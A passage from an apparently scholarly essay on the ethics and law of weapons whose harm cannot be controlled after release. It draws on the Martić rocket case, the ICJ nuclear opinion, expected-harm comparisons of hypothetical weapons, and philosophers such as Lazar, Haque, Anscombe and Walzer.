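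A more useful test may be whether a weapon's effects would stay in the desert. An inaccurate missile is fairly harmless there because a miss lands on sand, but soldiers infected with a contagious disease eventually go home and can carry it with them. Even anthrax, which seldom passes between people, is hard to keep in one place. In 1942 British scientists tested it on Gruinard, an uninhabited Scottish island, and an infected sheep's carcass apparently washed up on the mainland and killed livestock there. The island stayed closed until 1990. Choosing an empty place can make up for bad aim much better than for effects that travel, so the case for banning the weapon itself is stronger for germ weapons than for the V-1.

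The ICRC (2026) thinks that some autonomous weapons might belong in the same category, namely those whose functioning machine learning can alter after activation.

### Rockets over Zagreb

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) decided a case of this kind. On 2 and 3 May 1995, after a Croatian offensive, the forces of Milan Martić, president of a breakaway Serb territory in Croatia, fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb. The attacks killed seven people and injured more than 200. Each rocket carried 288 bomblets packed with steel pellets.

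Martić's defence argued that there were military targets in the city. The trial judges, in their 2007 judgment, thought this made no difference, because the rocket could not have hit them reliably. It was unguided, and the crews fired it from close to its maximum range of about 50 kilometres, at which it could land a kilometre off in any direction. It could therefore land anywhere in a circle of roughly 314 hectares, while the bomblets from one rocket covered about two. The judges called the Orkan an indiscriminate weapon and sentenced Martić to 35 years in prison for this and other crimes. The appeal judges left the sentence unchanged.

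It is unclear whether the judgment found the weapon itself unlawful, although people often cite it for that. The judges relied on the rocket's characteristics together with the range at which it was fired in this case, and they stressed how densely populated Zagreb was. The same reasoning would not apply if the rocket were fired from ten kilometres at a large airfield. The judges therefore used the language of an unlawful weapon to condemn what may have been an unlawful use of the rocket.

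The fault they found was also inaccuracy, which falls under clause (b), so the judgment offers little guidance on weapons that hit their targets and then cause harm that nobody can limit.

### Nuclear weapons before the International Court of Justice

The United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the court wrote that their destructive power "cannot be contained in either space or time". Even when read with Article 51(4)(c), that sentence did not settle the question, because several governments denied that it was true of every nuclear weapon.

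Britain asked the judges to consider a low-yield nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas or troops in a sparsely populated area, where few civilians might die. The United States likewise defended a small number of accurate low-yield attacks on military targets outside cities. The judges observed that no state had specified the precise circumstances that would justify such a use, or shown that it would not escalate into all-out nuclear war. But they also said they lacked grounds to conclude that every possible use would break the law.

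The court split seven to seven on the main question, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui decided it with his casting vote. The court held that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Three of the seven judges who voted against (Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma) did so because they thought the use of nuclear weapons was always unlawful, so ten of the fourteen judges considered it at least generally unlawful.

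The reference to survival is hard to reconcile with an absolute ban on uncontrollable effects, because a country's desperation does not make fallout any easier to control. If high enough stakes can make such effects lawful, the ban is a proportionality test with a very high threshold.

Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, voted against the majority because he thought some uses of nuclear weapons could be lawful. He gave the example of a nuclear depth charge that destroys a submarine about to launch nuclear missiles, far from any civilians. Moxley, who sat on the board of a lawyers' group opposed to nuclear weapons, admits that if nothing else were involved such a use "sounds as if it must be lawful". But he argues that something else would always be involved, since an enemy with one such submarine probably has others, along with allies, and would probably strike back. He cites a statement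 in a 1995 American doctrine manual that there can be "no assurances" that a conflict involving weapons of mass destruction would be controllable.

Escalation is a serious danger, but it is a different kind of lost control from fallout, which spreads without anyone deciding that it should. The enemy decides whether to retaliate, and might do so even if the submarine were sunk with an ordinary torpedo. Moxley has a stronger argument when he says that wind and weather carry the radiation from even a small weapon, although in mid-ocean the fallout might not reach anyone in a dangerous amount.

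Some NATO states also dispute whether Article 51(4)(b) and (c) cover nuclear weapons. When they joined the Protocol, they declared that its new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg explain that a state that considers these clauses new in 1977 could treat its nuclear weapons as exempt from the rule on indiscriminate weapons. They add that the ban on indiscriminate attacks binds every state regardless. Such a government could therefore keep the weapon but would still have to justify each use.

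### What the rule leaves to ethics

The legal texts give some idea of when a weapon's effects must be limited, but they do not explain why. Most of them are consistent with the view that loss of control matters only because it endangers civilians. The absolute bans seem harder to explain on that view, since they could forbid a gas while permitting a bomb expected to harm as many civilians. But a ban without exceptions may save more lives than judging the risk case by case, because commanders misjudge risks and so do scientists, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did. Speed limits similarly apply even to drivers who could safely go faster.

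Someone who thinks that losing control is wrong in itself can cite the same absolute bans as evidence that the law recognizes a separate wrong. They must then explain why the law allows a drifting mine to remain active for an hour, or one scattered mine in a thousand to remain active after four months. The most likely explanation is a compromise with states that wanted to keep their mines and would not have agreed to stricter terms. The delegates who voted for Article 51 did not have to agree on whether uncontrolled harm is a separate wrong, and its wording is compatible with either answer.

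## Whether loss of control matters apart from the risk to civilians

The *reductive view* is that loss of control matters only because it endangers civilians. On this view, if two weapons are expected to do the same harm to civilians, it makes no further moral difference that one of them cannot be controlled.

The view explains why hardly anyone minds that a bullet cannot be called back once fired. It also explains why a mine with a timer seems better than one without, since fewer people will step on it.

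On the reductive view, loss of control matters only because of the risk to civilians. The best support for this view is that anyone who rejects it must sometimes choose the weapon that kills more people. Suppose an uncontrollable weapon would kill 10 civilians on average, and a controllable one would do the same military job but kill 11. Someone who gives loss of control some weight of its own would have to choose the controllable weapon if the difference were small enough, perhaps 10.1 deaths instead of 10. It would be hard to justify that choice to the family of the extra victim. This argument isn't decisive, since many people accept more deaths in other cases, such as when they refuse to frame an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill several others. But they can usually explain what is wrong with framing him, and someone who rejects the reductive view needs a comparable explanation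 of what is wrong with losing control.

### Are weapons of mass destruction morally special?

Philosophers have debated a similar question about "weapons of mass destruction", which by convention means nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In *Weapons of Mass Destruction: Are They Morally Special?* (2008), Steven P. Lee asks whether these weapons deserve the special condemnation they receive, and whether they share some morally relevant property that other weapons lack.

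Destructive power doesn't distinguish weapons of mass destruction well from conventional weapons. Hashmi and Lee, in *Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), point out that some conventional bombing raids in the Second World War caused more casualties than the atomic bombs did, and that killers in Rwanda murdered hundreds of thousands of people with machetes. Some chemical weapons only incapacitate people temporarily.

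Hashmi and Lee therefore focus on who is killed. They call nuclear weapons, and most biological and chemical ones, "inherently indiscriminate" because anyone who uses them in war is almost sure to kill many civilians, whatever the aim. A nuclear explosion is so large that it would kill civilians almost anywhere. Chemical and biological weapons work poorly against protected soldiers, so users are more likely to target civilians, who usually have no protection.

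That definition fits the reductive view closely, because it depends on civilian deaths and not on control. It would cover a perfectly controlled weapon that was sure to kill many civilians, but not a germ that escaped from the battlefield only one time in ten, even though nobody could stop the germ once it had escaped.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made a similar argument about gas in Philosophy Talk's radio discussion *Weapons of Mass Destruction*. He saw no moral difference between gassing 1,500 civilians and shooting them, except that gas is illegal and using it sets a precedent. His comparison is less useful for judging loss of control, because in both cases the killers meant to kill those people. A bad precedent matters largely because it may lead to more deaths later, and those deaths already matter on the reductive view.

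Enemark (2011), in *Farewell to WMD*, would give up the category of "weapons of mass destruction", partly because analogies between nuclear and biological weapons mislead governments about how to protect people from each. Someone who holds the reductive view, that loss of control matters only because of the risk to civilians, does not need the category either, because they can estimate the likely deaths from each use of each weapon. There may still be practical reasons to ban a whole class of weapons.

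### Escalation as a risk like any other

Michael Walzer wrote that nuclear weapons "explode the theory of just war", but the philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks the ordinary rules still apply to them. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) considers the claim that even a very limited nuclear strike would probably set off uncontrollable escalation. He treats this as a question of proportionality, in which the wider war counts according to its likelihood. He finds "considerable plausibility" in the claim that virtually any use would be disproportionate, but allows that escalation would be very unlikely in some conceivable cases.

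The risk of escalation can outweigh the direct harm of a strike. Suppose a strike on a remote base would kill 100 civilians directly and had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed 10 million. The expected toll would be 100,100, nearly all of it from the wider war. Even if the chance of that war were one in 100,000, it would double the expected toll of the strike. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so there is little evidence for choosing between those probabilities.

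McMahan also observes that a threat of "limited" nuclear use is credible as a deterrent because such use could escalate. A government that makes the threat is therefore relying on the danger of losing control. If losing control were always wrong in itself, that reliance would count against the strategy regardless of its results. On the reductive view, the danger has to be weighed against any wars the threat prevents, and the strategy may or may not be justified.

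### Three weapons and the price of control

Three imaginary weapons make the reductive view easier to test. Each destroys the same target, so their military value is equal throughout.

Weapon A is certain to kill 10 civilians. Weapon B usually harms no civilians, but it has a 10% chance of going wrong and killing 100, and nobody can stop it. Weapon C is the same as B except that it has a recall that works 80% of the time when the weapon goes wrong. The last row of the table shows a less reliable version of C.

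| Weapon | Chance of going wrong | Chance that the recall then works | Possible civilian deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Does not apply | Does not apply | 10 for certain | 10 |
| B | 10% | No recall | 10% chance of 100 | 10 |
| C | 10% | 80% | 2% chance of 100 | 2 |
| Unreliable C | 50% | 80% | 10% chance of 100 | 10 |

If a weapon goes wrong with probability *p*, its recall works with probability *r*, and *n* people die when it goes wrong and is not recalled, the expected death toll is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *n*. The recall saves *p* × *r* × *n* lives on average. For C, control therefore saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 lives on average. The same recall would save 40 if the weapon went wrong half the time, and none if it never did.

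On the reductive view, using B can therefore be seriously wrong. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Thomas Hurka treats the two conditions as independent. An act of war can do a tolerable amount of harm for the good it achieves and still be wrong because a less destructive act would have achieved the same good. If the target is important enough to justify 20 civilian deaths, all three weapons are proportionate, at least assuming expected deaths are the right measure. But a commander who uses B when C is available adds eight expected deaths for no military gain, so the attack is unnecessarily harmful.

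A recall function may make a weapon less reliable, because the enemy can try to jam or imitate the signal. Suppose this made C a little less likely than B to destroy the target. On a traditional reading of necessity, C would no longer count as an alternative, and the commander could use B. McMahan discusses a similar result for individual self-defence in *The Limits of Self-Defense* and calls it "perverse". He thinks the necessity condition should allow a lower chance of success in exchange for less expected harm. A small loss of reliability would often be worth accepting to save eight lives.

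The reductive view gives no such guidance about A and B, because both have an expected toll of 10. Yet many people would hesitate more over B. They may be responding to a feature of the risk that the average leaves out. If so, a more careful version of the reductive view could accommodate their hesitation.

### A small chance of a large disaster

A small chance of many deaths may be worse than a larger chance of fewer deaths, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, discusses a definition from the decision theorist Ralph Keeney, by which a probability *p* of *k* deaths is more catastrophic than a probability *p′* of *k′* deaths if *pk* = *p′k′* and *k* is larger than *k′*. By this definition B is more catastrophic than A, since 0.1 × 100 equals 1 × 10 and 100 is larger than 10.

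Keeney's definition ranks the two risks by how catastrophic they are, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should prefer the less catastrophic one. A government that did prefer it could count a large disaster as worse than the same number of separate deaths. If 100 deaths in one disaster were as bad as 150 separate deaths, B's weighted toll would be 15, making it worse than A.

People react differently to large accidents than to many small ones. Stefánsson contrasts the train fire at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people and led to two days of national mourning, with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010, which few would call a catastrophe. But public mourning is poor evidence of what people would choose when planning for future risks. *Catastrophe aversion* (2016), published by ICSI, a French industrial safety institute, reviews studies of attitudes to social risks and finds more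 evidence against a special aversion to catastrophes than for it.

Fairness can even favour B. Suppose A would kill the 10 people living next to the target, while B would expose each of 100 villagers to a 10% risk of death. B spreads the danger more evenly. Stefánsson describes a similar case with two people, in which either one of them dies for certain or each has an independent 50% risk of dying. Giving both the same risk seems fairer, but it creates a 25% chance that both will die.

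To set fairness aside, suppose A would kill 10 of those same 100 villagers, and nobody could know in advance which ones. Every villager would then face a 10% risk of death from either weapon. The weapons would differ only in whether the deaths come together. A would certainly leave 90 survivors, while B would leave either 100 or none.

Deaths that occur together can do extra harm. In another of Stefánsson's examples, a remote village has only two doctors and would struggle to replace them. If one dies, the other can carry on, but if both die, the village has no doctor. Losing both is therefore more than twice as bad as losing one. Similarly, the death of all 100 villagers would also destroy their community, including its school and any customs that only they kept up.

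These are good reasons to avoid B, and the reductive view can include them by counting harm to communities as well as individual deaths. They are much less convincing as an explanation of what is wrong with uncontrollable weapons in general. Mines mostly kill and injure people a few at a time, often over decades, so someone who objected only to large disasters would have little reason to oppose them.

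A well-controlled weapon can create the same sort of risk as B. An accurate bomb aimed at a bunker might have a 10% chance of killing 100 civilians because there is a 10% chance that they are sheltering there. In February 1991 two American laser-guided bombs hit their intended target, a bunker in Baghdad that planners believed was a command post, and killed hundreds of civilians inside.

### When nobody knows the odds

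The 10% figure for B is an assumption. A forecaster might give only a range for a real gas attack, and perhaps not even a range for a new disease.

Suppose experts can say only that B will go wrong between 5% and 30% of the time. Its expected toll is then between 5 and 30 deaths, while A's is still 10. Stefánsson describes a cautious rule for such cases, which economists call *maxmin expected utility*, that compares options by the worst expected result the evidence allows. A beats B on this rule because 10 deaths are fewer than 30. C beats both because its expected toll runs from 1 to 6 over the same range of malfunction rates.

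A cruder rule ignores probability and compares only the worst possible outcomes. It also prefers A to B, but it treats B and C as equally bad, because C's recall might fail and 100 people might die. The rule therefore gives no weight to a recall that works eight times in ten. This makes worst-case reasoning a poor way to argue for control, although it sounds like the natural one. *The Ethics of the Bomb*, in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, makes a related complaint that debates over nuclear deterrence leave too much out when they consider only the best and worst cases.

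The opposite mistake is to ignore small chances. A commander who treated any chance below 5% as zero would ignore C's 2% chance of disaster and see no point in improving the recall to reduce it to 0.2%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects to such a cut-off because it makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one with the same probability. Small risks also add up. If the malfunctions were independent, an army that used C 50 times would have about a 64% chance of at least one disaster.

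Uncertainty also makes proportionality harder to judge. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, report that abstract discussions have tended to treat certainty as a threshold, requiring the attacker to be "certain enough". Suppose a commander had to be 95% sure that an attack would kill no more than 20 civilians. This test would seem sensible in rejecting B and allowing C, but it would also allow a weapon with a 4% chance of killing 10,000 people, although its expected toll is 400.

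The philosopher Seth Lazar rejects such thresholds in *In Dubious Battle*. He prefers a decision-theoretic approach, based on how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. That seems better for uncontrollable weapons, whose worst outcomes are often the unlikely ones.

A commander can usually weigh the risk without knowing the exact probability. If a target justifies at most 20 civilian deaths and B would kill 100 if it went wrong, B is proportionate as long as the chance of that is no more than 20%, since 0.2 × 100 is 20. The commander needs only good reason to think the chance is within that limit. If experts put it between 5% and 15%, the attack is proportionate, but if they can only say between 5% and 30%, the commander cannot tell. With a contagious disease, the number of deaths may be as uncertain as the chance of an outbreak, so nobody can say what the limit is.

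An attacker who has no idea how much harm a weapon will do shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two ways of justifying harm. Either the victims are *liable*, which means roughly that they have lost their usual protection through their own conduct, as a murderous attacker has, or the harm is the lesser evil. Villagers downwind of a battle have done nothing to become liable, so the attacker has to show that harming them is the lesser evil, which is impossible without some idea of how large the harm will be.

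This reply explains more than the other two. It gives a good reason to condemn plague even when a planner's best estimate of casualties is low, and that reason is still about what may happen to civilians. It also explains some of the discomfort about gas and fallout, as the forecasts before Castle Bravo illustrate.

Still, the fault lies in the attacker's ignorance, which can exist without loss of control. Bombing a building because of a vague rumour about who is inside has the same fault, even if the bomb is accurate. Conversely, harm can be predictable but impossible to stop, as with fallout in a steady wind. Chapa, writing in *Existenz*, says that ethicists have paid too little attention to how uncertainty from military artificial intelligence affects proportionality, and his concern covers many uses besides autonomous weapons. Software that only advises a commander could create that uncertainty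 even if the commander kept full control of the weapon.

### Does a riskier killing wrong its victim more?

In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building and kills Bruce, an innocent man trapped inside. In one version, she thought there was a 1% chance that anyone was there. In another, she could hear a voice and thought the chance was 80%. Most philosophers would say she is more to blame in the second version. Lazar argues that the killing itself is also a worse wrong in that version.

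The argument is partly about respect. If Allie goes ahead with the demolition despite an 80% chance of killing Bruce, she shows that she values not killing an innocent person at most 1.25 times as much as the demolition (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Going ahead at a 1% chance shows only that she values it at most 100 times as much, which is far less insulting to Bruce.

If Lazar is right, the principle counts more heavily against A than against B. The expected number of deaths is the same, but each death from A is a graver wrong because A's user knows that civilians will die, while B's user thinks there is a 90% chance that none will. Someone who objects to B because its harm is uncontrollable therefore has an extra consideration to overcome. A military reader might reply that A's user has faced up to the deaths, while B's user is gambling that there won't be any. A's user may be more honest in that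 respect, but the 10 victims have no less reason to complain.

### The same risk, with and without a recall

A and B differ in too many ways to isolate the value of control. The unreliable version of C is a better comparison for B. It goes wrong half the time and its recall fails in a fifth of those cases, so it has a 10% chance of killing 100 people, the same as B.

Neither aversion to catastrophe nor concern about deaths that occur together gives a reason to prefer one weapon over the other here. Lazar's principle doesn't either, because each user accepts the same chance of killing an innocent person. The only difference is that one user may be able to intervene after deployment.

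Some people will still feel that B is worse. A defender of the reductive view can reply that these people don't believe the stated odds. If the unreliable C went wrong 60% of the time instead of 50%, its expected toll would rise from 10 to 12. The same ten-point error about B would double its expected toll to 20. In practice, estimates are often wrong, and the recall would protect against some of the errors.

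A recall would not protect against all of them, because its success rate is also an estimate. If it worked only six times in ten, the unreliable C would also have an expected toll of 20. Even so, a recall lets its user act on information that arrives after deployment, such as a report that the weapon is heading for a village. Stefánsson notes that when the odds are unclear, it may make sense to value options that leave room for a better choice later. That is a strong practical reason to want a recall, and it fits the reductive view because the benefit of the better choice is fewer deaths.

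Another part of Lazar's argument might justify the feeling even if the odds are as stated. He thinks people have an interest in security, and that they are less secure the more others leave their survival to luck. With B, the villagers have a 90% chance of surviving, all of it luck. With the unreliable C, they have a 50% chance of surviving because nothing goes wrong, and a further 40% chance because someone recalls the weapon. Their safety then depends partly on another person's concern for them, which Lazar regards as valuable in its own right.

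This is probably the best argument for a difference between the weapons, but it credits the operator with rescuing the villagers from a danger the operator created. A man who pushes swimmers into deep water and pulls most of them out has not obviously treated them better than someone who exposes them to the same overall risk of drowning but cannot rescue them. The user of the unreliable C puts the villagers in danger five times as often as the user of B does. If the overall risk is the same and both users know it, the villagers seem to have no reason to prefer one weapon to the other.

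## Arguments that using an uncontrollable weapon is wrong in itself

If a weapon that can be recalled and one that cannot are equally likely to kill villagers, it is hard to say why the villagers would have more reason to object to the second. Someone who still thinks that losing control is wrong in itself has to explain the wrong by something other than the overall risk. The explanation might be the odds of hitting civilians instead of soldiers, the attacker's intentions, a duty to keep taking care after deployment, or the harm to people outside the war.

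An act can be wrong in itself without being wrong in every case. Most people think that breaking a promise needs an excuse even when nobody suffers from it, but they would still break one to save a life. Similarly, one could claim that losing control of a weapon's harm always counts against using it, though a good enough reason can outweigh this. That is much easier to defend than the claim that every use of an uncontrollable weapon is wrong. Langan (1982), in *The American Hierarchy and Nuclear Weapons*, written when America's Catholic bishops were debating nuclear weapons, argued that anyone who condemns every use of them has to prove that every conceivable use is wrong, and that it is fairly easy to describe a strike on tanks or missile silos that breaks no rule of just war theory. He also thought that danger alone could not support a rule without exceptions, because the feared harm may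 never happen and avoiding the danger may lead to something worse.

### Haque's test

Haque (2013), in *Killing with Discrimination*, considers two ways to justify the legal ban on indiscriminate weapons. The ban might just be a practical way to stop soldiers from harming civilians intentionally, unnecessarily or disproportionately, which would suit the reductive view. But Haque, a legal philosopher at Rutgers University, argues for something stronger:

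1. It is wrong in itself to use a weapon that is more likely to strike civilians than combatants.
2. Some weapons have those odds by their nature, and others have them only in particular situations.
3. Using a weapon with those odds is therefore wrong in itself, whatever other rules the attack breaks or obeys.

One reason to accept this test is that a weapon more likely to strike a civilian than a soldier tends to kill people without any military gain. Suppose a rocket has a 30% chance of hitting a barracks, and otherwise lands on a house and kills one civilian. An accurate bomb would certainly destroy the barracks, but would also certainly kill five civilians next door. The rocket fails the test, while the bomb passes, at least on a literal reading, because it is certain to strike both soldiers and civilians. But the rocket kills a civilian only when it misses the barracks, so that death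 brings no military gain, whereas the bomb's five civilian deaths accompany the gain that is supposed to justify them.

The same example shows a flaw in the test, which can lead an army to kill more civilians than necessary. An army that fires rockets one at a time until it hits the barracks will miss about 2.3 times on average (0.7 ÷ 0.3) and so kill about 2.3 civilians, while the bomb kills five. If the army may not use rockets, and the barracks is important enough to make the bomb proportionate, it will use the bomb and kill more than twice as many people for the same result.

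Haque could reply that the army has to justify each launch, not just the series as a whole. Each launch will probably kill a civilian and achieve nothing, and the army cannot justify that to the person in the house by pointing to a later rocket that might succeed. This reply works well if the army has only one rocket, but with ten it would have a 97% chance of hitting the barracks, and it seems more natural to judge the whole series as one attack.

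In *The Ethics of War*, a review of the anthology that contains the chapter, Azadegan criticizes Haque for not engaging with the philosopher David Rodin's account of the lesser evil. The criticism matters because preventing something much worse can sometimes justify infringing someone's rights. If the soldiers in the barracks were about to massacre a town, firing even a single rocket might be the lesser evil. The test would then show that something is wrong with the attack, but not whether to go ahead with it.

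Lawyers would probably resist reading a test like Haque's into the existing treaties. In *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, Sari (2025) rejects a related proposal by another lawyer, Luigi Daniele, that harm to civilians cannot count as incidental if an attack will affect at least as many civilians as military objectives. Sari answers that harm is incidental whenever it is an unwanted result of an attack on a military objective, and that armies are unlikely to respect rules that seriously reduce their chance of winning. His reading of "incidental" does not refute Haque, who compares the chances of hitting civilians and military objectives instead of counting how many of each are affected, as Daniele does. Sari's practical objection is also weaker against Haque, since armies seldom win wars with weapons that usually miss the enemy.

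The test is about odds, so an attack can fail it even when the weapon is controllable. Suppose a pilot drops a guided bomb on a farmhouse that has a one in four chance of containing enemy fighters and otherwise contains a family. The attack fails the test even though the pilot could steer the bomb away until the last few seconds. *Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque 2012) discusses how certain soldiers must be that the person they are attacking is a combatant, a question that arises however well they control their weapons.

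By contrast, gas released over an army in an empty desert passes the test. So does the gas attack on the barracks discussed earlier, since it is sure to strike soldiers and has only a 10% chance of reaching the village. Mines can pass too. According to Carnegie Council's *Ethics and Military Force* (2002), a mine need not be indiscriminate, because soldiers can lay it in a marked area or use a type that neutralises itself after a set time.

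Still, losing control can turn good odds into bad ones if the weapon lasts long enough. Suppose a mine has a 40% chance of killing a soldier in its first year, while civilians are away. If no soldier steps on it, it has an 80% chance of killing a civilian after the civilians return. Over its whole life, it has a 40% chance of killing a soldier and a 48% chance (0.6 × 0.8) of killing a civilian, so it fails the test. The same mine with a one-year timer passes easily. If Haque is right, using a weapon with bad odds is wrong in a way that proportionality misses, and people who use long-lasting weapons are especially likely to commit this wrong. But he gives no reason to object to an uncontrollable weapon that will probably hit only soldiers.

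### What the attacker can claim not to intend

One argument is that a weapon nobody can aim at soldiers alone is in effect aimed at everyone within its reach. Anyone who uses it among civilians therefore attacks them intentionally, which is wrong. On this view, a commander who releases gas near a village to attack a barracks cannot excuse deaths in the village as a side effect, even if he meant only to attack the barracks.

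The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe supplied the main idea behind this argument, which is that people intend the means they choose as well as the goal they want to reach. She accepted the doctrine of double effect but thought people abused it to excuse the bombing of cities. In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) mocks the notion that a bomber can make the deaths accidental by privately "directing" his intention elsewhere. She gives the example of a schoolmaster who puzzled a Catholic boy she knew by describing the presence of victims in Hiroshima and Nagasaki as accidental.

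In *Mr Truman's Degree*, a pamphlet against Oxford's decision to honour Harry Truman in 1956, Anscombe also considered attackers who can destroy their objective only by targeting something that includes many innocent people. She thought such attackers commit murder and cannot say the innocent people died by accident. Germany's V-1 attacks on London fit this description.

The gas attack fits this argument less well. A rough way to tell whether an attacker intends some harm as a means is to ask whether the plan would still work without it. A plan to break a country's morale by burning its cities would fail if everyone had already left them. The gas attack would still work if the village were empty, and the commander would be relieved to learn that it was. He has a definite target, and the danger to the village comes from what the gas may do afterwards.

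Using a contagious disease is harder for the attacker to defend. Suppose he infects the market traders of a garrison town so that they will pass the disease to the soldiers. The traders' illness is his means of reaching the soldiers, and Anscombe's point applies fully. If he instead infects the soldiers in their barracks and the disease later spreads to the town, the townspeople's illness is not part of his plan, although it may be just as predictable.

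Mines fall somewhere in between, as an English case from the 1820s suggests. A man named Holbrook set a spring gun, fired by tripwires, to catch whoever was stealing his tulips. A youth named Bird climbed the wall to fetch a neighbour's stray peahen, and the gun shot him in the leg. Holbrook wanted to shoot a thief, but he had set the gun to shoot anyone who touched a wire, so he could hardly call Bird's injury a side effect of shooting somebody else. Similarly, a soldier who lays a mine means it to explode under whoever treads on it, even if he hopes that will be an enemy. The court decided for Bird in 1828, largely because Holbrook had deliberately put up no warning notice so that he could catch the thief. If he had put up a clear notice, he could have said more plausibly that the gun was meant for thieves.

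Michael Walzer's demand that attackers also try to reduce the harm fits this case better than any theory about what Holbrook intended. One of Walzer's examples is Vemork, a plant in occupied Norway that produced heavy water, which the Allies feared would help Germany build an atomic bomb. Norwegian commandos sabotaged the plant in February 1943, after dozens of men had died in an earlier attempt. The planners had chosen a raid over bombing partly to spare Norwegian civilians. When American bombers attacked the plant that November, they killed about twenty civilians.

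People can meet part of Walzer's condition before they use an uncontrollable weapon. The gas commander can wait for a better wind or warn the village, even if he loses the advantage of surprise. If he does everything he reasonably can and no safer weapon would work, it seems unfair to say that he has not tried to reduce the harm. Under Walzer's condition, then, it is wrong to use gas carelessly or to choose it when a safer weapon would do, but losing control of a weapon's harm is not wrong in itself.

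Some philosophers deny that intention bears on permissibility. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be absurd to answer that it depends on his intentions, since he wants to know about the factory, the hospital and the likely deaths. Azadegan reports that Kai Draper, in the same anthology as Haque, argues that the legal distinction between harming civilians directly and indirectly has no good moral basis. Steinhoff, in *The Ethics of War*, another review of that anthology, doubts that people care about disrespect nearly as much as about material harm. People would much rather be the target of an attempted murder than die in a blameless accident. That is surely true, but it does not show that the attempted murder is less wrong.

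Other critics think Anscombe excused attackers too easily. She allowed that someone who bombs a munitions factory may merely foresee, rather than intend, the deaths of civilians there. Dumitrescu (2019) challenges this in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*. The law is in line with Anscombe's view, since it permits some attacks on military targets even when the attacker knows that civilians will die, as Wood (2026) explains in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. If either Dumitrescu or Thomson is right, intention would not distinguish uncontrollable weapons from ordinary ones. On Dumitrescu's view, the excuse that civilian deaths are a side effect may fail for accurate bombs too, and on Thomson's view, nobody needs that excuse.

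A defender of intention can answer Thomson by looking at what the pilot does next. If the factory's workers move its machines to another site, a pilot who wants to destroy munitions will follow the machines, while one who wants to kill children will still attack the hospital. An attacker's intention matters partly because it guides him as the facts change. Once the gas is in the air, a commander's intention can no longer guide the attack, and he cannot affect the outcome whether or not he hopes the village will escape.

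The argument from intention is strongest against attackers who use civilians to spread a disease, or who target a whole town because their weapon can't hit anything smaller. It has some force against people who lay unmarked mines. It is weak against a commander who uses gas, or an attacker whose weapon produces fallout that drifts further than expected.

### The duty to go on taking care

A surgeon who is on call for emergencies gets drunk. No patients arrive that night, so nobody comes to harm. Most people would still say that he did something wrong, because he made himself unable to do what he might have had to do. A similar argument applies to weapons:

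1. People who set something dangerous going must take reasonable steps to keep it from harming the wrong people, for as long as it stays dangerous.
2. To do that, they must be able to act on what they learn after setting it going.
3. Someone who uses an uncontrollable weapon knowingly gives up that ability.
4. It is wrong to make yourself unable to do your duty unless you have a good reason.
5. Using an uncontrollable weapon is therefore wrong unless there is a good reason for it, even if the weapon turns out to harm no civilians.

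The law contains something like this duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which Wood quotes, requires "constant care" to spare civilians. A user who cannot stop his weapon might object that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but this does not excuse him, because he should have kept some means of responding. In the same way, a borrower who gambles away the repayment money cannot excuse himself by saying that he has nothing left.

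This argument best answers the puzzle about bullets. What a user gives up depends on the time between release and harm, and on how likely something important is to change in that time. Suppose there is a 1% chance each minute that a civilian will walk into the target area. The times below are rough, but they differ so much that small errors hardly matter.

| Weapon | Time between release and harm | Chance that a civilian arrives in that time |
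|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet fired from 300 metres | 0.4 seconds | About 1 in 15,000 |
| Artillery shell fired at long range | 1 minute | 1 in 100 |
| Cruise missile flying 800 kilometres | 1 hour | 45 in 100 |
| Mine | A day or more | Almost certain |

People take about a quarter of a second to react to something they see. Even if a shooter could recall the bullet, he would barely have time to notice a civilian and press the button. He gives up almost nothing by using a weapon without a recall, so the duty to keep the ability to respond gives hardly any reason to object to it. Someone who lays a mine gives up a great deal, and should worry about the duty far more than a gunner should. The difference between the gas cloud and the bullet is therefore enormous, but it is one of degree, and the duty does not start to matter at any particular minute.

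New information also has to reach someone who can use it. A mine may lie in the ground for thirty years without the person who laid it hearing anything about the people who live nearby. At Loos, the problem was getting an order to the trenches in time. Giving up the ability to recall a weapon matters most when the user is likely to learn something important in time to act on it.

From the late 1950s, American nuclear bombers that took off on a warning of attack were to fly to a set point and turn back unless they received a coded order to continue. Land-based missiles take about half an hour to travel between the United States and Russia, and nobody can call them back. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites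 and radars and worked out within minutes that the attack was not real. If the United States had launched its missiles in response to the warning, they would have learned of the error while the missiles were still in the air.

The obvious objection is that the ability to respond is valuable only because it saves lives. A recall would have mattered in 1979 because it might have prevented a nuclear war, and that benefit is already part of the reductive view. Suppose two farmers burn stubble near a cottage. One burns it on a breezy day and stands by with a hose, while the other has no hose and waits for a still day. Each creates a 1% risk of burning down the cottage. The people who live there seem to have no reason to prefer one farmer to the other.

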